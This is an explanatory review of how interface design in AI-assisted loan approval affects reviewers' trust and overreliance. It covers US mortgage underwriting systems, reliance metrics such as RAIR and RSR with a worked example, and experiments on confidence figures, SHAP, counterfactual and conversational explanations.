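# How interface design affects trust and overreliance in AI-assisted loan approval

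## How AI-assisted loan decisions work and how reliance is measured

In AI-assisted loan approval, a model assesses an application and a person, the reviewer, makes the final decision after reading the model's output. The reviewer is a loan officer or underwriter at a lender or, in many experiments, a member of the public playing that role. The output shown to the reviewer is called the AI advice. It may be a recommendation to approve, a repayment score, or either of these with a confidence figure or an explanation. Interface design covers what the reviewer sees and when. These choices matter because models make mistakes. A reviewer who accepts all the advice delays decisions without correcting any mistakes, while one who ignores it loses the benefit of a model that may well predict repayment better than the reviewer does.

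In *Calibrated Coarsening*, an experiment with 150 lending professionals, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) give institutional and technical reasons for keeping a person involved in loan decisions. The institutional reasons include legal liability and the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act. The technical reason is that a person may know things that the model doesn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong think this technical reason is getting weaker. Firms such as Upstart and ZestAI assess borrowers with models that use hundreds of variables, often more than any single underwriter sees.

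### From application to decision

A loan applicant states their income, how much they want to borrow and why. The lender adds a credit report and whatever it can verify, such as payslips or bank statements. A model trained on past loans turns this information into a score, usually an estimate of how likely the borrower is to repay or to fall seriously behind. A rule with one or more cut-offs turns the score into a recommendation. The reviewer reads the recommendation next to the file, may ask the applicant for another document, and approves or refuses the loan.

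For credit cards, instalment plans at a shop checkout and small unsecured loans, lenders usually let software decide within seconds, because the sums are small and there are many applications. A person reviews only the applications that the software flags, such as those with suspected fraud or a score close to the cut-off. Most applications for mortgages and larger business loans still go to a human reviewer.

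US mortgages are the easiest case to follow because the rules are public. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, offers them an underwriting system, Desktop Underwriter (DU). Under Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025), a lender can put an application through DU or underwrite it by hand. DU estimates the probability of serious delinquency and returns a recommendation. The lender must confirm that the borrower's information is accurate and complete, then decide whether to approve the loan. It remains "fully responsible" for judging the risk of each loan.

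The underwriter receives a findings report that gives the recommendation, the loan's eligibility and a list of remaining steps, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022). There are four possible results. Approve/Eligible means that the risk is acceptable and the loan is of a kind Fannie Mae will buy. Approve/Ineligible means that the risk is acceptable but the loan breaks some other purchase rule. Refer with Caution means that DU does not recommend approval, though the lender may underwrite the loan manually if the product allows it. Out of Scope means that DU cannot assess that type of loan.

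The findings may also include red-flag messages. One appears when a lender has resubmitted the same file unusually often, which can suggest that someone is adjusting the data until the recommendation changes. These messages don't affect the recommendation, and Fannie Mae warns that their absence does not mean it accepts the data. Without that warning, a hurried reader could easily assume that a file with no red flags has no problems.

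Underwriters are sometimes clearly right to depart from the model's advice. When a borrower gets a Refer with Caution because of serious errors in the credit report, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* allows the underwriter to work with the credit agency to correct the data and resubmit the file, or in some cases to underwrite the loan manually. The model has correctly processed false data in these cases, and people can discover this only by checking something other than its output.

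Freddie Mac, the other big government-sponsored buyer of US mortgages, runs a similar system called Loan Product Advisor, which sorts loans into Accept and Caution. A Caution "is not rejection", according to Freddie Mac's *Run with Opportunity*, a guidance page for lenders. But its *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* (2024) says that loan originators may take it for a "hard stop". Freddie Mac gives no figure for how often this happens. If it does happen, a label meant to prompt human judgement is working as a refusal, which is a problem with the interface and not with the quality of the model.

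Manual underwriting is also harder. Freddie Mac's *Home Possible Mortgage* (2026), a fact sheet for an affordable-lending programme, limits certain fixed-rate loans with a co-borrower who will not live in the home to 95% of the property's value with an Accept and 90% with manual underwriting. So whether or not the reviewer trusts the software, lending in spite of a Caution means more work for the reviewer and may require a larger deposit from the borrower.

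### Two errors, one of which nobody sees

Approving a loan that defaults rarely costs a lender the same as refusing one that the borrower would have repaid. Suppose a lender earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default. It takes ten good loans to offset one bad one, so approval makes sense only if the probability of repayment is above 10/11, or about 91%. Experiments tend to ignore this difference. Dreyfuss and Hoong, for example, paid participants 10 cents for each correct decision, whether they approved a loan that the borrower repaid or denied one that defaulted.

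The errors also differ in whether anyone finds out about them. A default shows up in the lender's books, but a rejected applicant has no repayment record with the lender, so nobody learns whether the refusal was a mistake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the outcome (the "label") exists only for cases that an earlier decision let through.

Lenders can observe repayment only on loans they approve. The model is therefore trained on people who were once approved, and its scores for the sort of applicant lenders usually refuse are extrapolations. The missing outcomes also make it harder to check the reviewer's decisions. If the AI recommends refusal and the reviewer approves anyway, the lender will know in a year or two which was right. If the reviewer refuses, whether against the AI's advice or following it, there is no loan and the lender can't tell whether the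 refusal was right. Defaults will therefore show when reviewers follow too many bad recommendations to approve, but the lender will have no such evidence when they follow too many bad recommendations to refuse.

Experimenters use old loans whose outcomes they know, so they can score every decision, including refusals. Dreyfuss and Hoong used real applications and trained their model on repayment data from Home Credit, a consumer lender. However, the pool holds only people whom a lender had already accepted. Such an experiment can show how reviewers treat advice, but it is a poor guide to how they would treat the applicants whom lenders used to reject at the first step.

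### Trust is not reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers measure by questionnaire. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), following older research on automation, defines trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Participants in the study rated their agreement with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale.

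Reliance is what the reviewer does with the advice, and it doesn't always match the reviewer's trust. In the paper's example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, while another may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also shape what people do. A loan officer with forty files to clear by evening may follow a model out of fatigue rather than trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper about AI advisers on personal and moral questions, cites research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*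 (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between trust questionnaire scores and following the AI's recommendation.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model. Half of them also saw the words that had driven the model's prediction. Average trust was nearly the same with this explanation (4.40) as without it (4.45). However, participants who had started with the wrong answer took up correct advice 39% of the time with the explanation and 30% without it, a difference right at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05). A lender that only surveyed its staff about trust could miss this kind of change in behaviour.

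### The measures

Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Overreliance can stem from automation bias, the tendency to give AI advice more weight than it deserves. Underreliance can stem from automation neglect, the tendency to give it too little weight, or from algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm performs better than the person. Under a common definition of appropriate reliance, which Fok and Weld (2023) quote in *In Search of Verifiability*, people agree with the AI when it is correct and disagree when it is not. They add that the literature does not define the term well.

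The simplest measures of reliance are the agreement rate and the switch rate. The agreement rate is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer changed to the AI's answer. A reviewer could score 100% on both with a broken model, so neither rate shows whether the reviewer was right to follow the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures to fill that hole. They need a particular procedure, in which the reviewer decides alone, then sees the advice, then decides again. With both decisions on record:

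- RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases where the reviewer switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the reviewer was first wrong and the AI right
- RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases where the reviewer held firm ÷ all cases where the reviewer was first right and the AI wrong

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. A low RAIR means underreliance, and a low RSR means overreliance. A reviewer who always switches to the AI's recommendation gets a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while one who never switches gets a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

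Neither measure counts cases in which the reviewer and the AI start with the same answer. If both say "approve" and the reviewer then approves, nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between an AI leading a reviewer to abandon a correct decision and the reviewer being unable to get the case right in the first place. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) adopted both measures for the same reason and added accuracy on only the cases where the reviewer and the AI initially disagreed.

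However, offices seldom work this way. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the AI's advice, and that asking for one can anchor the reviewer to that initial judgement. An underwriter who opens the DU findings before forming a view has no first decision to record. The lender can then calculate the agreement rate but not RAIR or RSR, and because of selective labels it can check correctness only for the loans it made.

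Researchers have not agreed on one way to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers, selected from 729 search results, that measured it through behaviour. Ten took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, judging reliance only by whether the final decision followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two took a "dominance" view, judging reliance by whether the AI's influence on the person helped or harmed the decision. The most common measure was plain accuracy, used in 16 papers. Thirteen papers reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance. Twenty of the 22 studied lay people or crowd workers, and only two used loan data, so most of what researchers know about measuring reliance comes from people judging things like hotel reviews or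 bird photographs.

### A worked example

A reviewer might go through 100 old applications whose outcomes the researchers know. For each one, the reviewer decides alone, sees the AI's recommendation to approve or refuse, and then decides again.

| First judgement | Applications | After the advice | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | Reviewer keeps the answer | 55 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | Reviewer switches on 20 | 20 |
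| Only the reviewer right | 10 | Reviewer holds firm on 3 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Reviewer keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 78 |

RAIR is 20/25, or 0.80, and RSR is 3/10, or 0.30. After an initial disagreement, this reviewer usually switches to the AI's answer when it is right, but also when it is wrong. Of the 35 initial disagreements, 27 end with the AI's answer, a switch rate of 77%. Including the 65 cases in which they agreed from the start, the agreement rate is 92%. The AI was wrong on 20 applications, and the reviewer's final decision matched the AI's in 17 of them.

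Final accuracy is 78%, compared with 65% for the reviewer alone and 80% for the AI alone. If the reviewer had settled every disagreement correctly, accuracy would have been 90%, because this procedure cannot correct the ten cases that both got wrong.

So the advice helped the reviewer a good deal, and the lender would still have made slightly better decisions with no reviewer at all. The arithmetic is simple. Compared with working alone, the reviewer gains 20 correct decisions by switching and loses 7, which takes 65 up to 78. Compared with the AI, the reviewer overrules it 8 times, rightly in 3 cases and wrongly in 5, which takes 80 down to 78. In general the person beats the model only if

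RSR × (cases only the reviewer had right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases only the AI had right).

Here the comparison is 3 against 5. With the same RAIR, the reviewer would have to keep their own decision in at least 6 of the 10 cases to come out ahead.

If this reviewer followed the AI in every disagreement, RSR would drop to zero and all 20 pieces of wrong advice would go through, yet accuracy would rise to 80%. An interface that only made people follow the AI more often would therefore look like an improvement on any test that reported accuracy alone. Schoeffer and colleagues make this point about explanations and other aids. They also prove that a reviewer who cannot tell right advice from wrong should not expect to beat the AI. With a model that is right 80% of the time, someone who follows 92% of its advice at random will on average be right in 0.92 × 80 + 0.08 × 20 = 75.2% of cases. The reviewer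 in the example does better than that, so the eight overrides show some ability to spot wrong advice, but not enough to make up for the five that were mistaken.

The rate of overreliance depends on how it is calculated. The reviewer followed wrong advice in 17 of 20 cases, or 85%. Leaving out the cases where the reviewer was already wrong before seeing the advice gives 7 of 10, or 70%. The formula in the appendix of the review by Raees and Papangelis divides the same 7 by all 35 initial disagreements, which gives 20%. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the term to a reviewer's decisions as a whole rather than to single cases. They say a reviewer over-relies when the rate of agreement with the AI is higher than the AI's accuracy, here 92% against 80%. Comparing overreliance across two experiments therefore requires checking the formulas first, because the choice of formula alone can produce a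 fourfold difference.

The meaning of "appropriate" reliance also varies. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The reviewer in the example does not meet this standard. Neither did the participants in the researchers' own hotel-review experiment, whose accuracy did not change significantly after they received the advice.

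*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates losses caused by following the AI too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart. Roughly speaking, the reviewer above could recover the two points between 78% and 80% by always following the AI. Gaining the ten points between 80% and 90% would require knowing when to overrule it, which depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. If its errors are random, with no detectable pattern, Schemmer and colleagues accept that the reviewer should always follow the AI whenever it is better on average. Systematic errors, such as a run of refusals caused by faulty credit reports, give a reviewer a pattern to look for.

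## Showing a prediction, a confidence figure and four kinds of explanation

The simplest thing a lender can put in front of a reviewer is a number. In 2019 Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested how much a risk score helps lay people judge loans, and whether other ways of presenting it help more. Each of their 732 participants in the loan setting read profiles of 40 loans from Lending Club, a US online lender, and estimated the chance of default in steps of ten percentage points. Green and Chen scored each estimate against the loan's known outcome as

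1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. An estimate of 20% earns 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if the borrower defaults.

One of the six groups worked without the model. The other five all saw its estimate of the default risk, but in different ways. One group saw only the number, one found it already filled in as the answer on the form, one saw it after making their own estimate, one saw it with a list of the attributes that raised or lowered the risk, and one saw it and then learned the loan's real outcome after each answer.

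Participants without the model averaged 0.757, and those with the bare number averaged 0.802. The model alone scored 0.823, so participants would have done better by copying it. Filling in the answer or listing the reasons made no significant difference compared with the bare number. Estimating first raised the average to 0.813. Feedback lowered the average to 0.779, apparently because a loan either defaults or doesn't, and many participants moved towards answers of 0% or 100% after seeing the first result.

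The risk score improved the average estimate, but participants showed little ability to judge how accurate the score or their own estimates were. More confident participants did not make better estimates in any group, and in two of the loan groups they made worse ones. Only the group that saw reasons relied more on the score when it was more accurate, and the same design had the opposite effect in a parallel experiment about criminal defendants.

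### When better estimates don't produce better decisions

An estimate of risk is only one input to a decision. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) studied government home-improvement loans, where the lender wants to avoid defaults but also to help applicants on low incomes. Half of the 1,100 participants saw a risk score. Within each half, about three quarters approved or rejected 30 applications, and the rest estimated the default risk for 40 applications. They separated the tasks because asking people to estimate risk would itself have drawn their attention to it.

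The score cut the average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and raised the accuracy of the estimates from 0.75 to 0.83 on the same scoring scale. Despite the lower estimates, the rejection rate hardly changed, going from 22.1% to 23.1%, and the share of decisions that matched the borrower's later repayment fell from 72.2% to 70.5%. At the same level of perceived risk, the odds of rejection were 2.09 times as high with the score as without it. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%.

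Green and Chen conclude that the score made participants more averse to risk. In their simulations, the better estimates alone would have lowered the rejection rate to 14.9%, but the extra caution raised it to 23.2%. Participants didn't seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

These numbers may instead reflect a change in how people use percentages. Without a score, people may call an ordinary applicant "40% risky" while approving most such applicants. They then learn from the model's figures that an ordinary applicant's risk is nearer 20%. If they reject the same people as before, the odds of rejection at any given percentage go up even though nobody has become more cautious. Since no participant gave both an estimate and a decision, the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. Under either one, adding an accurate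 risk score may not help a lender refuse fewer good borrowers.

Later experiments used displays closer to those in lenders' own systems. Participants made yes-or-no decisions with a model's recommendation on the screen. Researchers varied the accompanying information about the model's confidence, its accuracy in tests, and how it had reached the recommendation.

### Six versions of one screen

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested six versions of a loan approval screen on 288 lay participants, 48 for each version. One version showed only the applicant's details. Another added the model's recommendation to accept or reject, its confidence in that recommendation, and its accuracy on test data. The other four showed all of this plus an explanation, each in a different style.

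The applications came from a public dataset of 614 loan requests, each with eleven attributes such as income, loan amount and credit history. Cau and Spano trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, which was right on 83% of the test cases. Participants practised on eight applications, learning the correct answer after each. They then decided eight more without feedback and earned a bonus of 12 pence for each correct decision.

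Every participant who saw AI information saw the 83% figure, but the model was right on only five of the eight scored cases, or 62.5%. Cau and Spano had included a larger share of its mistakes so that there would be enough wrong advice to study overreliance.

Participants saw the advice straight away and decided once, so reliance here just means agreement with the AI.

### What each explanation shows

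The four styles are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose the model recommends refusing an applicant who earns 3,000 a month, wants to borrow 150,000 and has a poor credit history. (The applicant and the figures in the examples below are invented.)

For an **example-based** explanation, the software finds the three applicants in the training data who are nearest to this one. It measures distance across all the attributes, after putting them on a common scale so that a difference of 1,000 in loan size does not outweigh a difference in credit history. The reviewer sees the three neighbours and the model's prediction for each, with any differences from the applicant highlighted. The model might predict refusal for two of them and approval for the third, who asked for 110,000.

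The **feature-based** explanation uses SHAP, a method that divides the prediction among the applicant's attributes with a formula from game theory. In effect, SHAP adds the attributes one at a time, records how far each addition moves the prediction, and averages over the possible orders. The contributions sum to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. If the average probability of acceptance is 70% and this applicant's is 30%, the bars on the chart must add up to −40 percentage points, perhaps −36 for credit history, −9 for the loan amount and +5 for a partner's income.

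**Rule-based explanations** use a method called Anchors, which searches for a short if-then rule under which the model almost always gives the same answer, whatever the applicant's other attributes. For this applicant, the rule might be "if credit history is poor and the loan is above 120,000, refuse". The screen also shows the rule's precision (how often the model's answer agrees with the rule when it applies) and its coverage (the share of applications to which it applies). Cau and Spano required a precision of 95% and looked for the rule with the widest coverage at that level.

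**Counterfactual.** A method called DiCE generates altered versions of the applicant's profile that would get the opposite recommendation, and picks versions that differ from one another. The reviewer sees three of them with the changes highlighted. In one, the only change might be a good credit history. In another, the applicant might ask for 80,000 and earn somewhat more, and in the third, the applicant might have a partner with a good income.

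All four kinds of explanation describe how the model behaves. They are not evidence that it is right about this applicant, because a mistaken refusal would come with an equally clear chart.

### Right and wrong advice

Participants who saw AI advice responded to the eight scored applications as follows. The last column shows cognitive load, which Cau and Spano measured by asking participants to rate how hard the decision was, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult).

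| AI advice | AI confidence | Advice was | Followed it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | High | Right | 90.4% | 3.1 |
| Reject | High | Right | 85.4% | 3.3 |
| Accept | Low | Right | 71.2% | 3.8 |
| Accept | Low | Right | 56.2% | 3.7 |
| Reject | Low | Right | 44.2% | 3.8 |
| Accept | High | Wrong | 85.4% | 3.3 |
| Reject | High | Wrong | 72.9% | 3.4 |
| Accept | Low | Wrong | 72.1% | 3.5 |

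On average, participants followed wrong advice 77% of the time and right advice 70% of the time. They made the correct decision in 52% of cases, barely better than chance, whereas always following the AI would have given them 62.5%. Some of the people who followed wrong advice would have made the same mistake unaided, so the 77% overstates how much harm the advice did. Still, there is no sign that participants distinguished good recommendations from bad ones.

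No style of explanation demonstrably improved accuracy over the recommendation and confidence figure alone. Cau and Spano had expected feature-based explanations to give the highest accuracy. Their estimated effect was positive (log-odds 0.34, p = .035) but missed the .01 threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The estimated effect of counterfactual explanations was slightly larger (0.39, p = .015) but also missed the threshold. Direct comparisons between the versions showed no significant differences in accuracy.

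Counterfactuals looked better in a follow-up analysis that separated right advice from wrong. When the advice was right, they did more to raise agreement (a difference in log-odds of 0.98, p = .005) and to make the decision feel easier (by 0.48 points, p < .001) than when it was wrong. The results for accuracy are harder to interpret, because the statistical model has a positive term for counterfactuals (0.87, p = .0015) but a negative term for counterfactuals combined with right advice (−0.84, p = .013). Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but sometimes confuse people when the AI is right.

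That is hard to reconcile with the result on agreement, because agreeing with correct advice is the same as being correct. A more natural reading is that 0.87 is the effect when the advice is wrong, and that the effect when it is right is 0.87 − 0.84, or practically nothing. On this reading, counterfactuals helped people reject bad advice with almost no effect on their use of good advice, which is what a lender would want. This finding is tentative, though, because the analysis was exploratory, each group had 48 people, and only three pieces of advice were wrong.

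Curiously, the example-based version had no measurable effect, although it looked almost the same as the counterfactual one, with three applicants in a table and the differences highlighted. Readers may simply follow the majority when they see similar applicants, refusing the loan if two of the three were refused. A counterfactual shows them which attribute would change the recommendation, so they can consider whether it should matter so much.

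Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP chart (p = .015). A lender that asked its staff which explanation they found clearest might well choose the chart, even though the evidence that it improves their decisions is no stronger than for counterfactuals.

### Why the confidence figure mattered so much

The confidence figure had a much clearer effect than any explanation. High confidence multiplied the odds of agreeing with the AI by about 3.4 (log-odds 1.22, p < .01) and lowered the difficulty rating by 0.41 points (p < .01). In the table, average agreement is 84% with high confidence and 61% with low confidence.

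The participants knew little about lending, and the accuracy figure was the same on every screen, so confidence was the only plain signal of reliability that changed between applications. Cau and Spano had predicted that it would act as a tiebreaker once people believed the model was fairly accurate in general. A high figure also saved effort, because participants could accept the recommendation and move on.

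Earlier experiments that Cau and Spano review found a similar effect of confidence, but their findings on stated accuracy are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that people predicting incomes followed the AI more when its confidence was high, without becoming more accurate. Yin and colleagues (2019) found that a higher stated accuracy increased reliance in a speed-dating task, though the effect could change with the accuracy people observed for themselves. He and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect of stated accuracy in a loan prediction task. Cau and Spano kept stated accuracy fixed at 83%, so their experiment can't show whether it affects reliance.

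Relying on the confidence figure makes sense if it is well calibrated, meaning that predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In the scored applications, however, high-confidence advice was right in two cases out of four, and low-confidence advice in three out of four. A reviewer who accepted every high-confidence recommendation and reversed every low-confidence one would have got three of the eight right. Someone who ignored the figure and copied the AI would have got five right. The figure led participants to make both kinds of error. They followed 79% of the high-confidence advice that was wrong and rejected 43% of the low-confidence advice that was right.

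Cau and Spano drew the cases at random but fixed this mix of confidence and correctness in advance, and the mix in a lender's real portfolio would probably be better. The confidence figure also had a problem unrelated to the choice of cases. The low-confidence figures ran from 9% to 43%, but when there are only two possible answers, the one a model prefers must have a probability of at least 50%.

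The confidence figures could be that low because Cau and Spano derived them from entropy, a measure of how evenly a model's probability is spread over the possible answers. On the simplest such scale (one minus the entropy in bits), a prediction with an 80% chance of being right scores 28%. Experts may find this scale useful, but a lay participant who reads "accept, confidence 28%" could reasonably conclude that rejecting is the better bet.

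In the test data, the confidence figures were far from ordinary probabilities. About three quarters of the cases scored below 61.6, so the average could be at most 71% even if all the others scored 100, yet the model was right 83% of the time. Cau and Spano tried several standard methods of recalibrating the model's probabilities, found no clear improvement, and list the uncalibrated confidence as a limitation. Recalibration alone wouldn't have fixed the display if the software still converted the probabilities into something else. A lender that wants to show a confidence figure should probably first check that its reviewers read it as intended.

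### The follow-up on local and global explanations

Averages can hide whether explanations help only some people. Cau and Spano measured need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, with six questions, such as whether the person prefers complex problems to simple ones, and split participants at the median. Among those who saw explanations, the two halves did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .78) or cognitive load (p = .47). Both halves ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, then the explanation, then the AI information. This ranking seems inconsistent with the strong effect of the confidence figure, so people's own accounts of what influenced them may not be reliable.

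Cau and Spano (2025) examined the same trait in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*. They pooled part of the loan data with data from their experiment on screening job candidates, for a total of 242 participants. They compared local explanations, which break down a single prediction, with global ones, which summarise how the model behaves in general. They call the analysis confirmatory, but it reuses data from the two earlier experiments, so it isn't an independent replication. In the loan data, the "global" explanation was the Anchors rule, which the software generates for a single application, so that part compares a SHAP chart with a rule rather than local with global explanations.

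When the AI was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83, and a local explanation multiplied them by 1.46 (p = .030). The second result is only limited support for local explanations, because when the analysis includes only correct advice, anything that makes people agree with the AI more will look like an improvement in accuracy.

The test on wrong advice is more informative but less reliable. It used 133 decisions in which the AI was both wrong and unsure. Local explanations appeared to reduce overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increase it among people with a high need (p = .041 for the interaction). Cau and Spano suggest that analytical people engage more with the explanation and persuade themselves that the AI's answer is right.

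The paper's figures for this effect are inconsistent. In the text, overreliance fell from about 28% to 11% in the low group and rose from 17% to about 24% in the high group. The coefficients in the regression table imply a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80%. The directions match, but the levels implied by the table are much higher and fit better with the original loan experiment, where 72% followed the one piece of wrong, low-confidence advice. With a p-value this close to .05 and so few decisions, a lender would have little reason to give its staff personality tests and assign them different screens.

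### Ranges instead of single examples

A counterfactual such as "accept if the loan were 80,000" doesn't show whether the model would also accept 85,000. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested counterfactuals that give ranges, on the theory that a range conveys more about where the model's decision changes. A loan version might be "accept if the loan were between 75,000 and 90,000 and monthly income between 3,200 and 3,600".

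The study's 236 online participants estimated Dutch house prices, not loan risks. Each person saw the AI's predictions either with no explanation or with SHAP scores, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations (p < .05). The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that interval counterfactuals are better than single-point ones. When participants later had to predict what the AI would say about a new house, no group clearly differed from the others, which suggests that they hadn't learned much about how the model worked.

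In the last part, participants chose for each house whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation (p < .01), but this difference disappeared when the experimenters hid some of the house's features. People tended to make larger errors when they estimated prices themselves, so delegating more was probably beneficial here. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, and they acknowledge that this leaves open whether the extra reliance was warranted. The same explanation might also make people more willing to rely on an inaccurate model.

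### How far this carries over to a bank

Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience of loan approval at 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 5. A person who doesn't know what a normal loan looks like has little basis for questioning a confident recommendation, and experienced underwriters might resist more. Cau and Spano urge caution in applying their results to experts. Green and Chen give some reason to expect that the results would partly carry over. They cite earlier research in which financial professionals were as prone as lay people, and sometimes more prone, to loss aversion and to being primed by talk of risk. This is an argument by analogy, and only experiments with lending professionals can test it.

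Another difficulty is what counts as a "correct" decision. The public dataset records whether each loan request succeeded, not whether the borrower repaid. Participants and the model were therefore counted as correct when they matched a past lending decision, even if that decision was a mistake. Green and Chen's Lending Club data do record repayment, but only for loans the lender granted.

The high share of wrong advice affects the number of bad decisions more than the rate of overreliance. If reviewers follow 77% of wrong recommendations, a model that is wrong 37.5% of the time leads to about 29 bad decisions per 100 applications, and one that is wrong 17% of the time leads to about 13. The 77% might also change with the model's error rate. Participants could learn in the practice round that the AI was often wrong, and they followed it anyway. Reviewers who go weeks without seeing a mistake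 could easily be less watchful.

Fatigue may also contribute to the overreliance that long experiments report. Green and Chen asked for 30 or 40 judgements in a row, and a bored participant may start clicking through. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested for this effect in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023). They had 47 people guess the occupations behind 50 short biographies with help from an AI that made exactly one wrong prediction in every block of five. Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block (p = .001), or about 13 points from the first block to the last, while people spent less and less time on each biography.

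If tiredness were the cause, shorter sessions should have helped. Zhang and colleagues had some participants do the blocks one at a time, at least an hour apart, and found no clear improvement. In one analysis, that group over-relied more. These participants complained about the number of sessions, so the design may have annoyed them in a different way. People may also come to trust an AI more the longer they use it, however the sessions are scheduled.

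Fatigue is less of a concern for Cau and Spano's results because their participants made only 16 decisions, including practice. But an underwriter with a full queue reviews a long series of similar files every day. If long series make people complacent, short experiments will understate complacency among underwriters.

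## Explanations through a dashboard or a chat assistant

A SHAP chart shows which attributes counted for or against an applicant, but a reviewer may also want to know whether a smaller loan would have been approved, for example. Developers have therefore built dashboards that offer several kinds of explanation under separate tabs, and chat assistants that choose an explanation to suit the reviewer's question. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) compared the two on loan applications. They expected people using the chat assistant to understand the model better, trust it more and rely on it more appropriately.

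### Five ways to present the same advice

The 306 online participants each judged ten applications from the public dataset that Cau and Spano also used. For each application, they first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy and named the three attributes that mattered most to them. Then they saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. They earned 5 pence for each correct decision.

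He and colleagues chose the ten cases so that the model was right on seven. In a pilot, 20 people without AI advice got about 60% right, so the advice was somewhat better than a typical participant's own judgement. In two of its three mistakes, the model rejected creditworthy applicants, an error that a lender's records never reveal.

One group saw the prediction and nothing else. The other four could also get answers to five questions:

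- How does a particular attribute affect creditworthiness in general? (The answer was a chart of how the model's output changes with that attribute.)
- Which attributes mattered most to this prediction? (A SHAP chart.)
- What is the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would reverse the prediction? (A counterfactual.)
- What would the model predict for a different profile? (The participant edited the figures and got a new prediction.)
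- What steps led to this prediction? (A path through a decision tree.)

The dashboard group opened these explanations from a menu. The scripted chat group clicked buttons to pick questions and had to look at two different explanations before moving on.

A fourth group used a chat with a similar script that adapted to the reasons they had given for their first decision. For example, if someone had named income as important, the assistant might offer to show how income affects the model's predictions. He and colleagues hoped this would make people test their own reasoning against the model's.

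The last group typed questions freely to an agent built on GPT-4, a large language model (LLM). The agent chose a suitable explanation method, ran it and described the result in its own words. This group was a follow-up outside He and colleagues' preregistered plan, so its results are more exploratory than the others.

### More agreement without more accuracy

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Adaptive chat | LLM agent |
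|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Agreement rate | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Switch rate | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four interfaces made people follow the AI significantly more than advice alone did. They also significantly lowered RSR, the share of cases in which participants who started with the right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. That share was more than half for people who saw only the advice and about one in nine for those who talked to the LLM agent, significantly lower than for the dashboard group. The adaptive chat, which was meant to encourage critical thinking, did no better than the ordinary scripted one.

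Average RAIR was higher with all four interfaces than with advice alone, but only the scripted chat differed significantly from advice alone in a direct comparison (0.60 against 0.35). Even this result is weak, because the overall test for RAIR gave p = .026 and missed the .0125 threshold that He and colleagues had set to account for testing four hypotheses. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .059), and every group averaged below the 70% it would have scored by copying the AI.

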